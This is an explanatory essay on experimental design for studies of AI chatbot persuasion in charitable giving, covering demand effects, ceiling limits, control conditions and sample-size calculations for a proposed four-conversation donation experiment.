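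The cheapest precaution is to run the control conversation on its own first. With 200 people, researchers can estimate the share who give nothing, or everything, to within about 7 percentage points. At £12 an hour for 15 minutes each, plus a £1 bonus, this costs about £800 before the recruitment website's fees. Researchers need the pilot's full distribution of gifts, since an average of 50% could mean that everyone gives half, or that half the people give everything and the rest give nothing.

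If many people give everything, a larger bonus leaves room for gifts to increase. Suppose that participants in the written-appeals experiment wanted to give the same amounts but had a bonus of $1. Almost nobody would give the whole bonus, and a 10-point shift would raise the average gift by about 8 points instead of 1.3. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because people tend to give more when they have more to give.

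Raising the bonus gets expensive because researchers pay all of it however people divide it. Going from £1 to £4 in the Save the Children experiment would have cost another £8,664. Maier and colleagues avoided most of that expense by offering a £97 lottery prize, but people may treat a small chance of paying as partly hypothetical.

A larger bonus does less to reduce the number of people who give nothing, since many who won't give a penny of £1 won't give a penny of £4 either. Researchers could choose a better-known charity or match each gift, so that giving up 10p sends the charity 20p. Both make giving more attractive, but they also change what the experiment measures. A chatbot that increases matched gifts to a famous charity may do little to increase gifts to an obscure campaign.

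Finer steps are easy to add. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the smallest possible gift in Britain was 30p, so someone who wanted to give 10p had to give either nothing or 30p. The 10-cent bonus in the written-appeals study had a similar problem, because 10 cents doesn't divide equally among six charities in whole cents. The differences between the model's posts and the human ones were also much smaller than one cent, so they must come from a minority of people who moved a cent or more. However, finer steps won't stop people from choosing round numbers, and they don't change the limits.

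Researchers can also split the results by how willing people were to give before the conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues recorded in the Save the Children experiment. This is a fair comparison, unlike one restricted to givers, because the chat can't have influenced an earlier answer. Researchers could invite only people with middling scores, but the result would then apply only to them.

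The disadvantage is that the question itself may change behaviour. Someone who has just rated her willingness at 20 out of 100 may feel she ought to stick to it. Asking for an actual donation before the chat gives a better baseline but probably makes this problem worse, because she then has an exact sum to be consistent with. Asking a day or two earlier would help, but some people wouldn't come back for the chat.

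### A ceiling on opinions and room to act

Rating scales also have endpoints, which can limit how far people's answers move. In their experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement from 0 to 100 and compared AI with human persuaders. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. They suggest the difference may partly reflect "less room for change" among people who already agreed.

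A signing threshold alone can make a uniform shift look like an opinion effect among sceptics and a signing effect among supporters. A ceiling on the ratings exaggerates this false contrast. Suppose a chat raises everyone's true support for a petition by one point, but the rating scale stops at 7. Sceptics go from 4 to 5, and the researchers record the full point. Half the supporters go from 6 to 7. The other half were already at 7, so their ratings can't rise, and supporters' average rating rises by only half a point. If people sign only when their true support passes 7, half the supporters now sign and none of the sceptics do.

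Hackenburg and colleagues found this kind of split in the political-action study. In the first of their two experiments, they counted people as supporters if they rated their agreement above 5 on the seven-point scale. Supporters could therefore rise by at most one point, while someone who started at 3 could rise by four. The researchers report that a robustness check pointed against a ceiling effect, which would be an obvious explanation for the split.

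That makes mobilisation a more credible explanation. It doesn't rule out a floor on signing, so a small effect among opponents is weak evidence that the chat failed to shift their views. Comparing people who began at 4 or 5 would help, because they have room to change their rating and are close enough to signing that a conversation could lead them to sign.

Limits on giving can also make an effect look smaller in donations than in ratings. In the written-appeals study, whether a model or a person had written a post explained about 2% of the variation in how persuasive people found it but only 0.2% of the variation in donations. This difference may reflect the limit on donations rather than a tendency for the model's writing to impress people without getting them to give. Participants could rate all six posts highly, and average ratings of around 5 out of 7 left room for higher scores. But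 they had only 10 cents to divide, and once they had given it all away, another cent for one charity meant a cent less for another.

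## When participants give because they think they should

A participant who has spent ten minutes hearing about hungry children may give 50p because she thinks the researchers hope she will and she wants to help them, even if she cares no more about the children than before. This is a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by what participants think the researchers want or expect. The psychologist Martin Orne warned in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" by working out the hypothesis and helping to confirm it.

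Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It balances the groups for generosity and income, but the persuasive chat can reveal what the researchers are hoping for, and only one group sees that chat.

### Four reasons for the same gift

Suppose a participant would give 20p of her £1 after a control conversation about recycling, but gives 50p after a chat about Save the Children. The chat may have convinced her that the charity does more good than she thought, or she may want to please the researchers. She may feel embarrassed to keep the money after agreeing with her chat partner that children matter, even if the partner never sees her choice. Or she may already have liked the charity, and the chat reminded her that she could give to it.

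A demand effect, in the strict sense, occurs only when participants act to please the researchers. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish it from social desirability bias, where people choose whatever seems most respectable, whether or not it helps the researchers. The two are hard to tell apart with donations, because giving looks good and also seems to be what the researchers want.

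Embarrassment also increases donations to real fundraisers. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door. When a flyer let households tick a box to refuse the visit in advance, donations fell by 28% to 42%, mostly in gifts under $10. Many small donors apparently gave because the fundraiser asked them in person.

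| Why she gave more | Would a real fundraiser also get this money? | Does she now think better of the charity? |
|---|---|---|
| The chat convinced her | Yes | Yes |
| She wanted to please the researchers | No | No |
| She felt embarrassed to refuse | Yes | No |
| The chat reminded her that she could give | Yes | No |

What counts as error therefore depends on the question. A charity that wants to know how much a chatbot could raise should subtract only the money people gave to please the researchers. A psychologist who wants to know whether the chat changed people's view of the charity should count only the money people gave because the chat convinced them. Someone worried about AI manipulation should also count the money people gave because the chatbot made them ashamed to refuse, since that is part of the danger.

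De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) make a similar point in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. An employee offered a bonus may work harder partly because the employer seems to want it, and a researcher measuring the bonus's total effect should count that response.

### Whether a real cost removes demand effects

Many researchers hope that using real money solves the problem, because participants will give to please the researchers only if they value that approval more than the money. If the amount is large enough, nobody will give it up for approval.

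The argument works for large, all-or-nothing sacrifices. But participants in the chatbot studies choose how much to give, and they may give a small amount to look good. At £12 an hour, a 10p gift costs them 30 seconds' pay.

The real price is even lower than 10p, because the money goes to a charity the participant may care about. De Quidt and colleagues' model of demand effects shows why. Written for a gift of *g* pence, it is

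*U*(*g*) = *v*(*g*) + *φEg*

Here *v*(*g*) is how much she values the split for its own sake, *φ* is how strongly she wants to please the researchers, and *E* is her belief about what they want, from −1 (she is certain they want small gifts) to 1 (she is certain they want large ones). She picks the gift with the highest total.

As an invented example, let *v*(*g*) = −(*g* − 20)²/100, measured in pence. Left alone, she gives 20p. Now suppose that *φE* is 0.2, so that each extra penny she gives brings her a fifth of a penny's worth of satisfaction from pleasing the researchers. Her best choice becomes 30p. Giving the extra 10p leaves her only 1p worse off by her own standards, because 30p is close to what she wanted to give anyway.

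If moving away from 20p bothered her twice as much, the same wish would add 5p instead of 10p. So a cost reduces the demand effect but doesn't remove it.

De Quidt and colleagues tested whether real stakes change how much people respond to what researchers want. They had people on Mechanical Turk divide $1 with a stranger, and told some that giving more would do the researchers a favour and others that giving less would. Some participants played for real money and the rest hypothetically. Participants responded about equally whether or not the money was real, although the researchers had expected real money to make them less responsive. The researchers suggest that the stakes may have been too low, or that people who receive more money may also feel more obliged to them.

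Pay did matter in another of their tasks, in which people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Asking people to work harder or less hard had about 3.5 times as much effect when they earned nothing for their score as when they earned a cent per 100 points. A real cost can therefore weaken demand effects, but having $1 to share with a stranger was apparently not enough.

Clicking is a rough check on whether people give to look good at little cost. In the political-action study, clicking sent money to the petition's organisation at much less cost to participants than donating, so people who only wanted to seem helpful should have clicked a lot more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and the increase was not statistically significant once they left out the child-poverty petition. This counts against a strong general wish to please,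 but people who had come to care more about the cause should also have clicked more, so the result fits neither explanation well.

### When people can take money or leave quietly

Dictator games also provide evidence that people give because of the situation. In experiments by List (2007) and Bardsley (2008), players gave less to strangers when they could also take money. De Quidt and colleagues summarise both papers as arguing that giving in these games is largely an artefact of the experiment. In the 2023 version, allowing players to take money hardly changed gifts to a charity. That doesn't rule out a wish to please, because someone who wants to seem generous can still give when taking is possible.

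Experiments that let people leave quietly give more direct evidence of embarrassment. In Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), people playing a $10 dictator game could leave with $9, and the other person would never learn about the game. About a third left. A purely selfish player would have stayed and kept $10, and a player who cared about the other person could have stayed and given something. The people who left paid $1 to avoid disappointing someone. Almost nobody paid to leave when the other person wouldn't have learned about the game anyway.

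A chatbot study could let participants pay a few pence to skip the donation screen. People who would pay to avoid the question probably give under pressure when they have to answer it.

### Putting bounds on demand effects

Researchers can't see how much of a participant's gift was meant to please them. To get around this, de Quidt and colleagues deliberately created demand effects in both directions and measured how much participants' behaviour changed. Their seven online experiments covered 11 standard tasks and about 19,000 participants.

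They start from the gap that researchers observe between two groups:

observed gap = true effect + *D*₁ − *D*₀

*D*₁ is the amount that the wish to please adds to the average gift in the persuaded group, and *D*₀ is the corresponding amount in the control group. If both are 5p, they cancel and the gap between the groups' average gifts is correct. If *D*₁ is 5p and *D*₀ is zero, the gap is 5p too large.

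To limit the possible error, the researchers randomly give some participants a cue to give more and others a cue to give less. Call the resulting average gifts *a*⁺ and *a*⁻. If the cues are stronger than any hints already in the study, the average gift without any wish to please lies somewhere between *a*⁻ and *a*⁺. With both cues in both groups, the true effect has these bounds:

*a*₁⁻ − *a*₀⁺ ≤ true effect ≤ *a*₁⁺ − *a*₀⁻

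The lower bound compares persuaded participants who were cued to give less with control participants who were cued to give more. If the persuaded participants still give more, the wish to please can't explain the whole effect.

De Quidt and colleagues used a weak cue and a strong one. In the weak cue, they told people that they expected them to give more, or less, than they normally would. The strong cue began "You will do us a favor if you". The table shows the average share of $1 that people gave to a stranger when the money was real.

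| Type of cue | Cue to give less | No cue | Cue to give more | Gap between the two cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (an expectation) | 31.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% | 6.4 pp |
| Strong (a favour) | 25.1% | 28.2% | 43.4% | 18.3 pp |

These gaps are 0.24 standard deviations for weak cues and 0.69 for strong ones. The averages across all 11 tasks were 0.13 and about 0.6, so giving was one of the more sensitive behaviours.

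Nearly all of the change was towards larger gifts. The weak cue to give more raised gifts by 6.9 points, while the weak cue to give less had no detectable effect. This is plausibly because people already think they should be generous, so a request to give less conflicts with what they believe is right. This is the less convenient result for chatbot studies, because any hint a fundraising chat gives about what the researchers want will favour larger gifts.

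The button-pressing task shows how the bounds work for a treatment effect. Paying people raised their effort by 0.69 standard deviations. With weak cues, the bounds were 0.67 and 0.75, so demand could have changed the estimate only slightly. With strong cues, they were 0.23 and 1.21, so the effect was still positive but its size is uncertain.

The method requires two assumptions. The first is that people, on average, change their choices in the direction the cue suggests, which seems safe. When de Quidt and colleagues had the same people choose first without a cue and then with a strong one, about 65% changed their choice in the requested direction, 30% didn't change it and only 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

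The cue must also be stronger than the hints participants have already picked up, and nobody can check this directly. De Quidt and colleagues compared their results with five studies that changed how closely participants felt watched, four of them by making gifts more anonymous. Those changes lowered giving by 21% on average. Switching from a cue to give more to a cue to give less lowered it by 17% when the cues were weak and 42% when they were strong. The weak cues are therefore about right for ordinary experiments, but I would want the strong ones after someone has spent ten minutes asking the participant for money.

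### Cues in charity donations and surveys

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used strong cues with a real charity. They gave 236 students $20 to split with a local food bank, once with the researchers matching the gift and once without. The published averages imply that students cued to give more gave about $1.60 more than students cued to give less, or 8% of the $20. That is less than half the 18-point gap in the $1 game, although the sum, recipient and participants were different.

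The researchers then considered whether an ill-intentioned colleague could hide a real effect by giving the two groups opposite cues. Matching raised the amount the food bank received from $8.92 to $17.54, a difference of $8.62. When they compared matched gifts under the cue to give less with unmatched gifts under the cue to give more, the difference was still $6.20.

They repeated the study with 756 people on Mechanical Turk and 732 on Prolific, where most of the chatbot studies also recruited. On Prolific, strong cues moved choices by about 0.10 standard deviations in each direction. This shift was never large enough to hide a real effect, but in one task where the true effect was about zero, opposite cues produced a false effect. False effects are more likely in large online samples, where even a small bias can be statistically significant.

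Mummolo and Peterson found even less. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 people, and randomly revealed the hypothesis to some of them. Their measure was

(effect among people who knew the hypothesis) − (effect among people who did not)

If participants try to help researchers confirm a hypothesis, the experiment's effect should be larger among those told the hypothesis. It wasn't, even though telling people the hypothesis made them more likely to identify it afterwards. Among those who weren't told, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The researchers also offered some people $0.25 to answer in a way that supported the hypothesis. This sometimes changed the results, but had no detectable effect when all the experiments were combined.

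*hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses the possibility that some participants ignored the information about the hypothesis because they were ignoring most of the survey. Many couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. People who have typed replies to a chatbot for ten minutes are probably paying more attention, so inattention may not stop them from giving because they think they should.

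Participants who want to help the researchers can also do so more easily in a donation study than in a survey experiment. A participant who wants to confirm that a chatbot can raise money only has to donate. In a survey experiment on whether people prefer news from sources that favour their own party, she has to understand the comparison and work out which answer supports the hypothesis.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) studied 2,254 people on Prolific. One of the three experiments used a simpler task, the dictator game. Reading the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about the study's purpose but not their behaviour. The team included Fiery Cushman, who had helped to run the philosophy contest.

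This conflicts with the 6.9-point rise that de Quidt and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk in 2016. The two studies recruited participants from different websites almost a decade apart, and stating the hypothesis may influence people less than stating an expectation about how much they will give. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects and that their likely impact is limited. I think that is right for most experiments, but a study in which someone spends ten minutes asking for a donation is not typical.

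### How much of the chatbots' effect could be demand

Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiments had no groups with opposing cues, so the best available check is to use estimates of demand effects from other studies. The table subtracts three such estimates from the published effects on donations, assuming that only the persuaded group wanted to please the researchers. The Prolific estimate is 0.10 standard deviations, or about 4% of the bonus if the standard deviation of donations is 40% of the bonus.

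| Borrowed demand effect | Claude, Save the Children (21.3 pp) | Canvassers, Save the Children (6.6 pp) | Political conversations (4.9 pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue, Prolific: 4 pp | 17.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Weak cue, $1 to a stranger: 6.9 pp | 14.4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong cue, $1 to a stranger: 15.2 pp | 6.1 | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the lower bound of the confidence interval for Claude's effect, 16.6 points, is larger than the biggest of these, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The smaller effects may be entirely genuine, but a demand effect of ordinary size could also explain them.

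The borrowed figures come from one-sentence cues in other tasks, so they could be too small for a ten-minute chat. They could also be too large, because a participant may realise that her chat partner wants her to donate without knowing what the researchers hope she will do, especially if she thinks they are studying whether people can resist persuasion.

### What an unrelated control conversation leaves in

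The unrelated control conversations in both of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies control for part of the reminder. Everyone in the Save the Children experiment had already rated the charity before the conversation, and they all saw the donation screen. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the arguments, so it would look the same even if half of the 21p came from simply being asked.

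A control group could have a conversation about the charity that ends with a plain request to donate and offers no reasons. The difference in giving between this group and the unrelated-chat group would show the effect of a reminder and a request. The rest of the persuasion group's increase would come from the arguments and how the persuader made them.

In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, the comparison group read one-sided information cards and could guess what the researchers might want about as easily as the people who chatted. This may be one reason the chats raised the share of donors by only about 2.5 points, though the cards were also persuasive.

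### Comparing two persuaders

Claude and the canvassers asked for money for the same charity, and their participants then saw the same donation screen. Comparing the two groups cancels out any embarrassment or wish to please that the conversations had in common, so the 14.7-point gap between Claude and the canvassers is better evidence than the gap between Claude and the control group.

Comparing the two groups removes only the pressure to give that they share. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but those who recognised an AI may have guessed that the study was about AI persuasion and given more to help, or less to prove that they could resist. This seems unlikely to explain the whole 14.7 points, though, because such guessing would have had to affect giving after Claude's conversations almost as much as an explicit request for a favour did in the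 $1 game, and not at all after the canvassers' conversations.

Claude may also have applied more pressure. Participants rated it 12.6 points higher than the canvassers for leading them from small commitments to larger ones, a technique that makes refusing feel inconsistent. A fundraiser could use the same technique, so the extra money belongs in a measure of how much a chatbot can raise. But a larger gift may reflect this pressure rather than a better opinion of the charity.

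Embarrassment should, if anything, have helped the canvassers more than the AI, since most people presumably find it more awkward to refuse a person. In the opinion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like when it sent short messages slowly. The Claude that raised money was not limited in this way and probably seemed less human than the canvassers.

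In the £97 advice experiment, some participants discussed their decision with a human advisor, while the control group decided alone. If being observed by a chat partner made people much more generous, the advised group should have given more, but they gave slightly less on average. An increase of more than about 4% of the prize is unlikely.

This is weaker evidence about fundraising, because the advisors weren't asking for money and over a third of participants doubted that they were talking to a person. An advisor can also offer an excuse not to give. A participant who gives only because she feels she should may welcome a chatbot's reminder that she has bills to pay. Maier and colleagues cite research on moral "wiggle room", which found that people behave more selfishly when they can stay uncertain about how their choices affect others.

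### What follow-ups can rule out

In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked with an AI still agreed with its position more than the control group did. The researchers argue that such lasting effects on opinions are hard to reconcile with participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

This is a good argument that the part of the effect that lasted was a real change of opinion. Participants have little reason to keep up a polite answer for ten months, though some may have remembered their earlier answer and wanted to be consistent. But most of the effect had disappeared by then, and the follow-up can't show whether that part came from real opinions that faded or from answers people gave to be helpful.

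Hackenburg and colleagues can't make the same argument for donations, because they found no detectable effect when they offered participants another £1 after four and a half months. But this doesn't show that the original gifts came from a wish to please. Someone moved in May by what a 50p gift could do may have forgotten it by September, and the follow-up could also have missed a small lasting effect.

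A wish to please doesn't clearly predict fading either. The same researchers were offering money for the same charity, so a participant who remembered what the researchers seemed to want in the spring could have tried to please them again.

Finding no effect at follow-up favours one explanation over the other only if that result was more likely under that explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follow-up would find no effect 80% of the time if Claude had really convinced people, and 90% of the time if they had only been pleasing the researchers (a demand effect). Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of a demand effect at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

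Opposing cues would be more informative than another long wait. Researchers could easily add them at the end of a chatbot study by having each participant make the donation choice again after a cue to give more or less, then paying out one of the two choices at random. De Quidt and colleagues got similar bounds whether participants chose twice in this way or separate groups received each cue. They warn that the cues stop working if participants are used to looking for researchers' hidden aims, which is another reason not to deceive people about where their money goes.

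## A worked example of designing and sizing an experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a persuasive chat makes people give up more of a £2 bonus than a plain request does. The Save the Children experiment couldn't show this, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive chats with an unrelated chat in which nobody asked for money. The design below keeps their charity, recruitment website and pay of about £12 an hour, and adds the missing groups. One percentage point of the £2 bonus is worth 2p.

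### Four conversations

The software randomly assigns each participant to one of four conversations with the same model. Afterwards everyone sees the same donation screen.

| Group | What the chatbot talks about | Request at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | Recycling | No |
| Plain request | Recycling | Yes |
| Neutral information | What Save the Children does and how it spends its money | Yes |
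| Persuasive chat | Why the participant should donate | Yes |

The software adds the request in the same words each time, for example, "The next question is about giving some of your £2 bonus to Save the Children. Please consider giving." The researchers instruct the model not to ask for money itself. Otherwise the persuasive model would probably ask several times and suggest amounts, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any increase in donations came from better arguments or from more requests.

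Suggested amounts can greatly affect how much people give. In *The power of asking*, Andreoni and Rao (2011) let recipients in a $10 dictator game send written requests. When recipients asked for exactly half, 39% got it. When they asked for more than half, they received less on average than people who couldn't ask at all. The disadvantage of banning the persuasive chatbot from suggesting amounts is that it becomes a weaker fundraiser than a real charity would use.

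The difference between the plain request and the unrelated chat is the effect of being asked. The difference between neutral information and the plain request is the effect of hearing about the charity first, which also makes the request seem less abrupt. The difference between the persuasive chat and neutral information is the effect of arguments, emotional appeals and pressure. The researchers answer the original question by comparing the persuasive chat with the plain request, and this difference combines the last two effects.

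The neutral-information conversation is the hardest to write, because facts can persuade too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. Conversations with more claims tended to change opinions more. If the neutral model gave 12 facts and the persuasive model gave 37, the number of facts alone could explain a difference in donations. Both models should therefore work from the same list of facts and write about the same amount.

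### How much a bare request can do

Several experiments suggest that a request with no arguments can raise giving substantially, so a group that is only asked to give is probably worth the expense.

Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed Salvation Army bell ringers outside a supermarket near Boston. Some stayed silent, and others said "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today." The spoken request contained no information about the charity, but it raised the number of givers and the amount given by 45% to 69%. The silent bell ringer resembles the donation screen in a chatbot study, since both offer a chance to give. The experiment covered only 16 blocks of time, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

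Fielding and Knowles (2013), in *Can You Spare Some Change for Charity?*, paid New Zealand students $19 for completing a survey. Some heard a spoken invitation to donate, while others passed a donation box as they handed in the survey. Nobody could see what any student gave, but the spoken invitation still had a very large effect. Each version ran in only a few sessions, so differences between sessions could explain part of the effect.

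Andreoni and Rao found that people gave 15% of the money when nobody could send a message and at least 24% whenever the recipient could. The wording of the requests made no detectable difference, but some groups had only 20 people making decisions. Bruttel, Stolley and Utikal (2018) had far more data in *Getting a Yes*, with 126 people making nearly 2,000 decisions. They found that longer, funnier and carefully spelled messages worked better, as did messages that explained why the writer needed the money. The writers chose what to say, so these features weren't randomised, but the result is a good reason not to assume content is irrelevant.

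### A real and a hypothetical bonus

The researchers also randomly divide each of the four groups in two, which makes eight cells. Everyone receives the £2 bonus. Half the participants learn on the donation screen that the researchers will carry out their choice. The other half learn that the choice is hypothetical and they will keep the full £2 whatever they answer. Because people find this out only after the conversation, it can't affect what they say to the chatbot or whether they leave early.

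The effect of the persuasive chat over the plain request can then be calculated twice, once for each kind of bonus. The difference between these two differences is what real money adds:

(persuasive chat − plain request, real bonus) − (persuasive chat − plain request, hypothetical bonus)

The interaction is the persuasive chat's effect on real donations minus its effect on hypothetical ones. If it is zero, a hypothetical experiment would have given the right effect, even if people in every condition said they would give more than they really would. If it is negative, the chat had a larger effect on what people said they would give than on what they gave.

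### Calculating the sample

Researchers need to choose the smallest effect they want to detect and the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Five points, or 10p, is close to the 4.9-point effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' political-action study. Researchers usually choose 80% power and a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none.

EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, gives this formula for comparing two equal groups:

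power = Φ(*τ*√*N* / 2*σ* − 1.96)

Here *τ* is the true effect, *N* is the number of people in both groups together, *σ* is the standard deviation of individual gifts, and Φ is the same bell-curve area as in the Tobit model. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level. Since Φ(0.84) is 80%, the expression in brackets has to equal 0.84, so *τ*√*N*/2*σ* has to equal 2.80. Solving for the number of people in each group, *n* = *N*/2, gives

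*n* = 2 × 2.80² × *σ*² / *τ*²

With a standard deviation of 40 points and an effect of 5 points, each group needs 2 × 7.85 × 1,600 / 25, or about 1,005 people. The power.t.test function in the free statistics program R, which the online guide *Power analysis* explains, gives 1,006. Doubling the effect to 10 points reduces the number to about a quarter, or 252.

Estimating the interaction requires more people because it combines the random errors of four group averages instead of two, so the 2 at the start of the formula becomes a 4.

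| What the researchers want to detect | People per cell | People in the cells compared |
|---|---|---|
| 10-point difference between two groups | 252 | 504 |
| 5-point difference between two groups | 1,005 | 2,010 |
| 10-point interaction | 503 | 2,012 |
| 5-point interaction | 2,010 | 8,040 |
| 2.5-point interaction | 8,038 | 32,152 |

The last row needs 16 times as many people as the second. This rule comes from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) and assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If real money removes the whole effect, the interaction is as large as the effect itself, and researchers need only twice as many people per cell. If real money removes 70% of the effect, they need about four times as many per cell, as Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out.

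Eight cells of 1,005 people make 8,040 participants. At £3 each for 15 minutes plus the £2 bonus, the total payment is £40,200 before the website's fees. This design has an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect with a real bonus, but only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. For a 2.5-point interaction, the chance falls to about 17%. The estimates that reached significance would then average about 6 points, more than twice the true size.

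The researchers could instead split the same 8,040 people among only the four cells that the interaction uses, with 2,010 in each. That would give 80% power for a 5-point interaction, but they could no longer separate the effect of the request from that of the conversation about the charity. If they care only about real donations, they can drop the hypothetical half and pay £20,100. That is probably the better choice for the question in this example when money is tight.

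### Asking about willingness first

Before the conversation, participants rate from 0 to 100 how willing they are to donate to Save the Children, so that the analysis can adjust for initial differences in generosity. This adjustment multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the rating and the amount donated.

| Correlation between earlier answer and gift | People per group for a 5-point effect |
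|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 |
| 0.3 | 915 |
| 0.5 | 754 |
| 0.7 | 513 |
| 0.83 | 313 |

The last row uses the correlation from the £97 experiment, where Maier and colleagues asked people in the advice groups for an actual amount before the chat. A willingness rating predicts the final amount less well. The intervals published for the Save the Children experiment imply that gifts still had a standard deviation of roughly 40 points after Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for willingness and other earlier answers. Gifts between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation much above 50, so those answers probably explained no more than about a third of the variation, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6.

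Asking beforehand might also shrink the effect, because people like to be consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by repeating six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans. Effects were slightly but consistently smaller when researchers asked the same question before and after. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the loss.

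Their experiments measured opinions, so the loss could be larger for donations. With a correlation of 0.5, asking the earlier question isn't worthwhile if it shrinks a 5-point effect below about 4.3 points.

Recruiting only 754 people per group based on a guessed correlation would be unwise. If gifts turned out to have a standard deviation of 45 points, the researchers would need 954 people per group even with a correlation of 0.5. Keeping 1,005 people per group and still asking about willingness gives them some protection against a bad guess.

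### Two sets of results that look the same

The table gives two invented sets of results for the eight cells, each showing the average gift as a percentage of the bonus.

| | First set, real bonus | First set, hypothetical | Second set, real bonus | Second set, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | 30 | 42 | 30 | 42 |
| Plain request | 34 | 47 | 43 | 51 |
| Neutral information | 37 | 51 | 44 | 53 |
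| Persuasive chat | 46 | 62 | 46 | 62 |

The two sets have the same top and bottom rows, so researchers who compared only the persuasive chat with an unrelated one would find the same 16-point effect on real gifts, worth 32p per person, in both. They would report it as persuasion each time.

In the first set they would be mostly right. The request alone adds 4 points and neutral information another 3, but the persuasive chat adds 9 more. The chat therefore raises 12 points (24p) more than the plain request. With 1,005 people per cell, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 15.5 points.

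People in the first set name amounts 12 to 16 points larger in every row when the bonus is hypothetical. The persuasive chat raises the amount over the plain request by 15 points with the hypothetical bonus and 12 with the real one. The interaction is therefore −3 points, with an interval from −7.9 to 1.9, so there is no clear evidence that real money changes the effect. A hypothetical experiment would have badly overstated how much people give but estimated the chat's effect reasonably well.

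In the second set, the request accounts for 13 of the 16 points of apparent persuasion. The persuasive chat raises 3 points (6p) more than the plain request, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.5 points. A charity could get most of the extra money by adding two sentences to the end of a chat about recycling. But the interval includes 5 points, so the researchers shouldn't conclude that the arguments had no effect.

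The hypothetical answers in the second set are misleading. People say they would give 11 points more after the persuasive chat than after the plain request, but they actually give only 3 points more. The interaction is −8 points (interval −12.9 to −3.1), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the chat made people want to sound generous, or it persuaded them to give more only when giving was free.

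A common mistake is to test each effect for significance separately instead of testing the interaction. Suppose the persuasive chat's advantage were 4 points with a hypothetical bonus and 3 points with a real one, each with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Only the first would be significant, and a researcher might conclude that the effect vanishes when the money is real. But the interaction would be only −1 point, with a margin of error of nearly 5. Data Colada lists this error among the likely reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

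### What to fix before recruiting

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can usually find one that favours their hypothesis. They can prevent this by publishing a dated plan before the first participant arrives.

The plan should name one main result. In this example, it is the average share of the real bonus that people give after the persuasive chat, minus the average share they give after the plain request, adjusted for prior willingness. All other results are secondary, including the interaction, which would have to be large for this sample to detect it.

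The plan should also include the exact equation. For the four cells in the interaction, it could be

gift = *a* + *b*₁*P* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*PR* + *cW* + error

where *P* is 1 for the persuasive chat and 0 for the plain request, *R* is 1 for a real bonus and 0 for a hypothetical one, and *W* is prior willingness. The interaction is *b*₃. It is easy to mistake *b*₁ for the overall effect of the chat, but it is the effect with a hypothetical bonus only. The effect on real donations is *b*₁ + *b*₃.

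The main analysis counts gifts of nothing as 0 and gifts of the whole bonus as 100, and any Tobit estimate is a secondary check. The researchers should also test which amounts the donation screen accepts. In the £97 experiment, a technical error let people enter up to £100, and eight people entered more than £97. Maier and colleagues counted those gifts as £97, which made no difference to the results, but a rule written in advance would keep readers from wondering about that choice.

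Anyone who reaches the donation screen stays in their assigned group, however little they typed. Attention checks should come before random assignment, because the chat could affect who passes a check given afterwards. In the first political-action experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised 8,412 people, of whom 339 dropped out and 73 failed an attention check, leaving 8,000. At that rate, this design would need to start with about 8,450 people.

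Dropouts matter particularly in a study of requests. Outside the supermarket, nearly a third of the shoppers heading for a door where a bell ringer was asking for donations used another entrance when one had no bell ringer. Similarly, someone who expects a request in a chat can close the window to avoid it.

If more people drop out of one group than another, the researchers can calculate a range for the effect, known as Lee bounds. Suppose 97% of the plain-request group reach the donation screen, but only 94% of the persuaded group do. The researchers make the proportions equal by removing about 3% of the remaining plain-request group. They calculate the effect twice, once with the most generous people removed and once with the least generous removed. In the first set of results, the 12-point effect would become a range from 10.9 to 14.1 points. The method assumes that anyone who stayed for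 the persuasive chat would also have stayed for the plain request.

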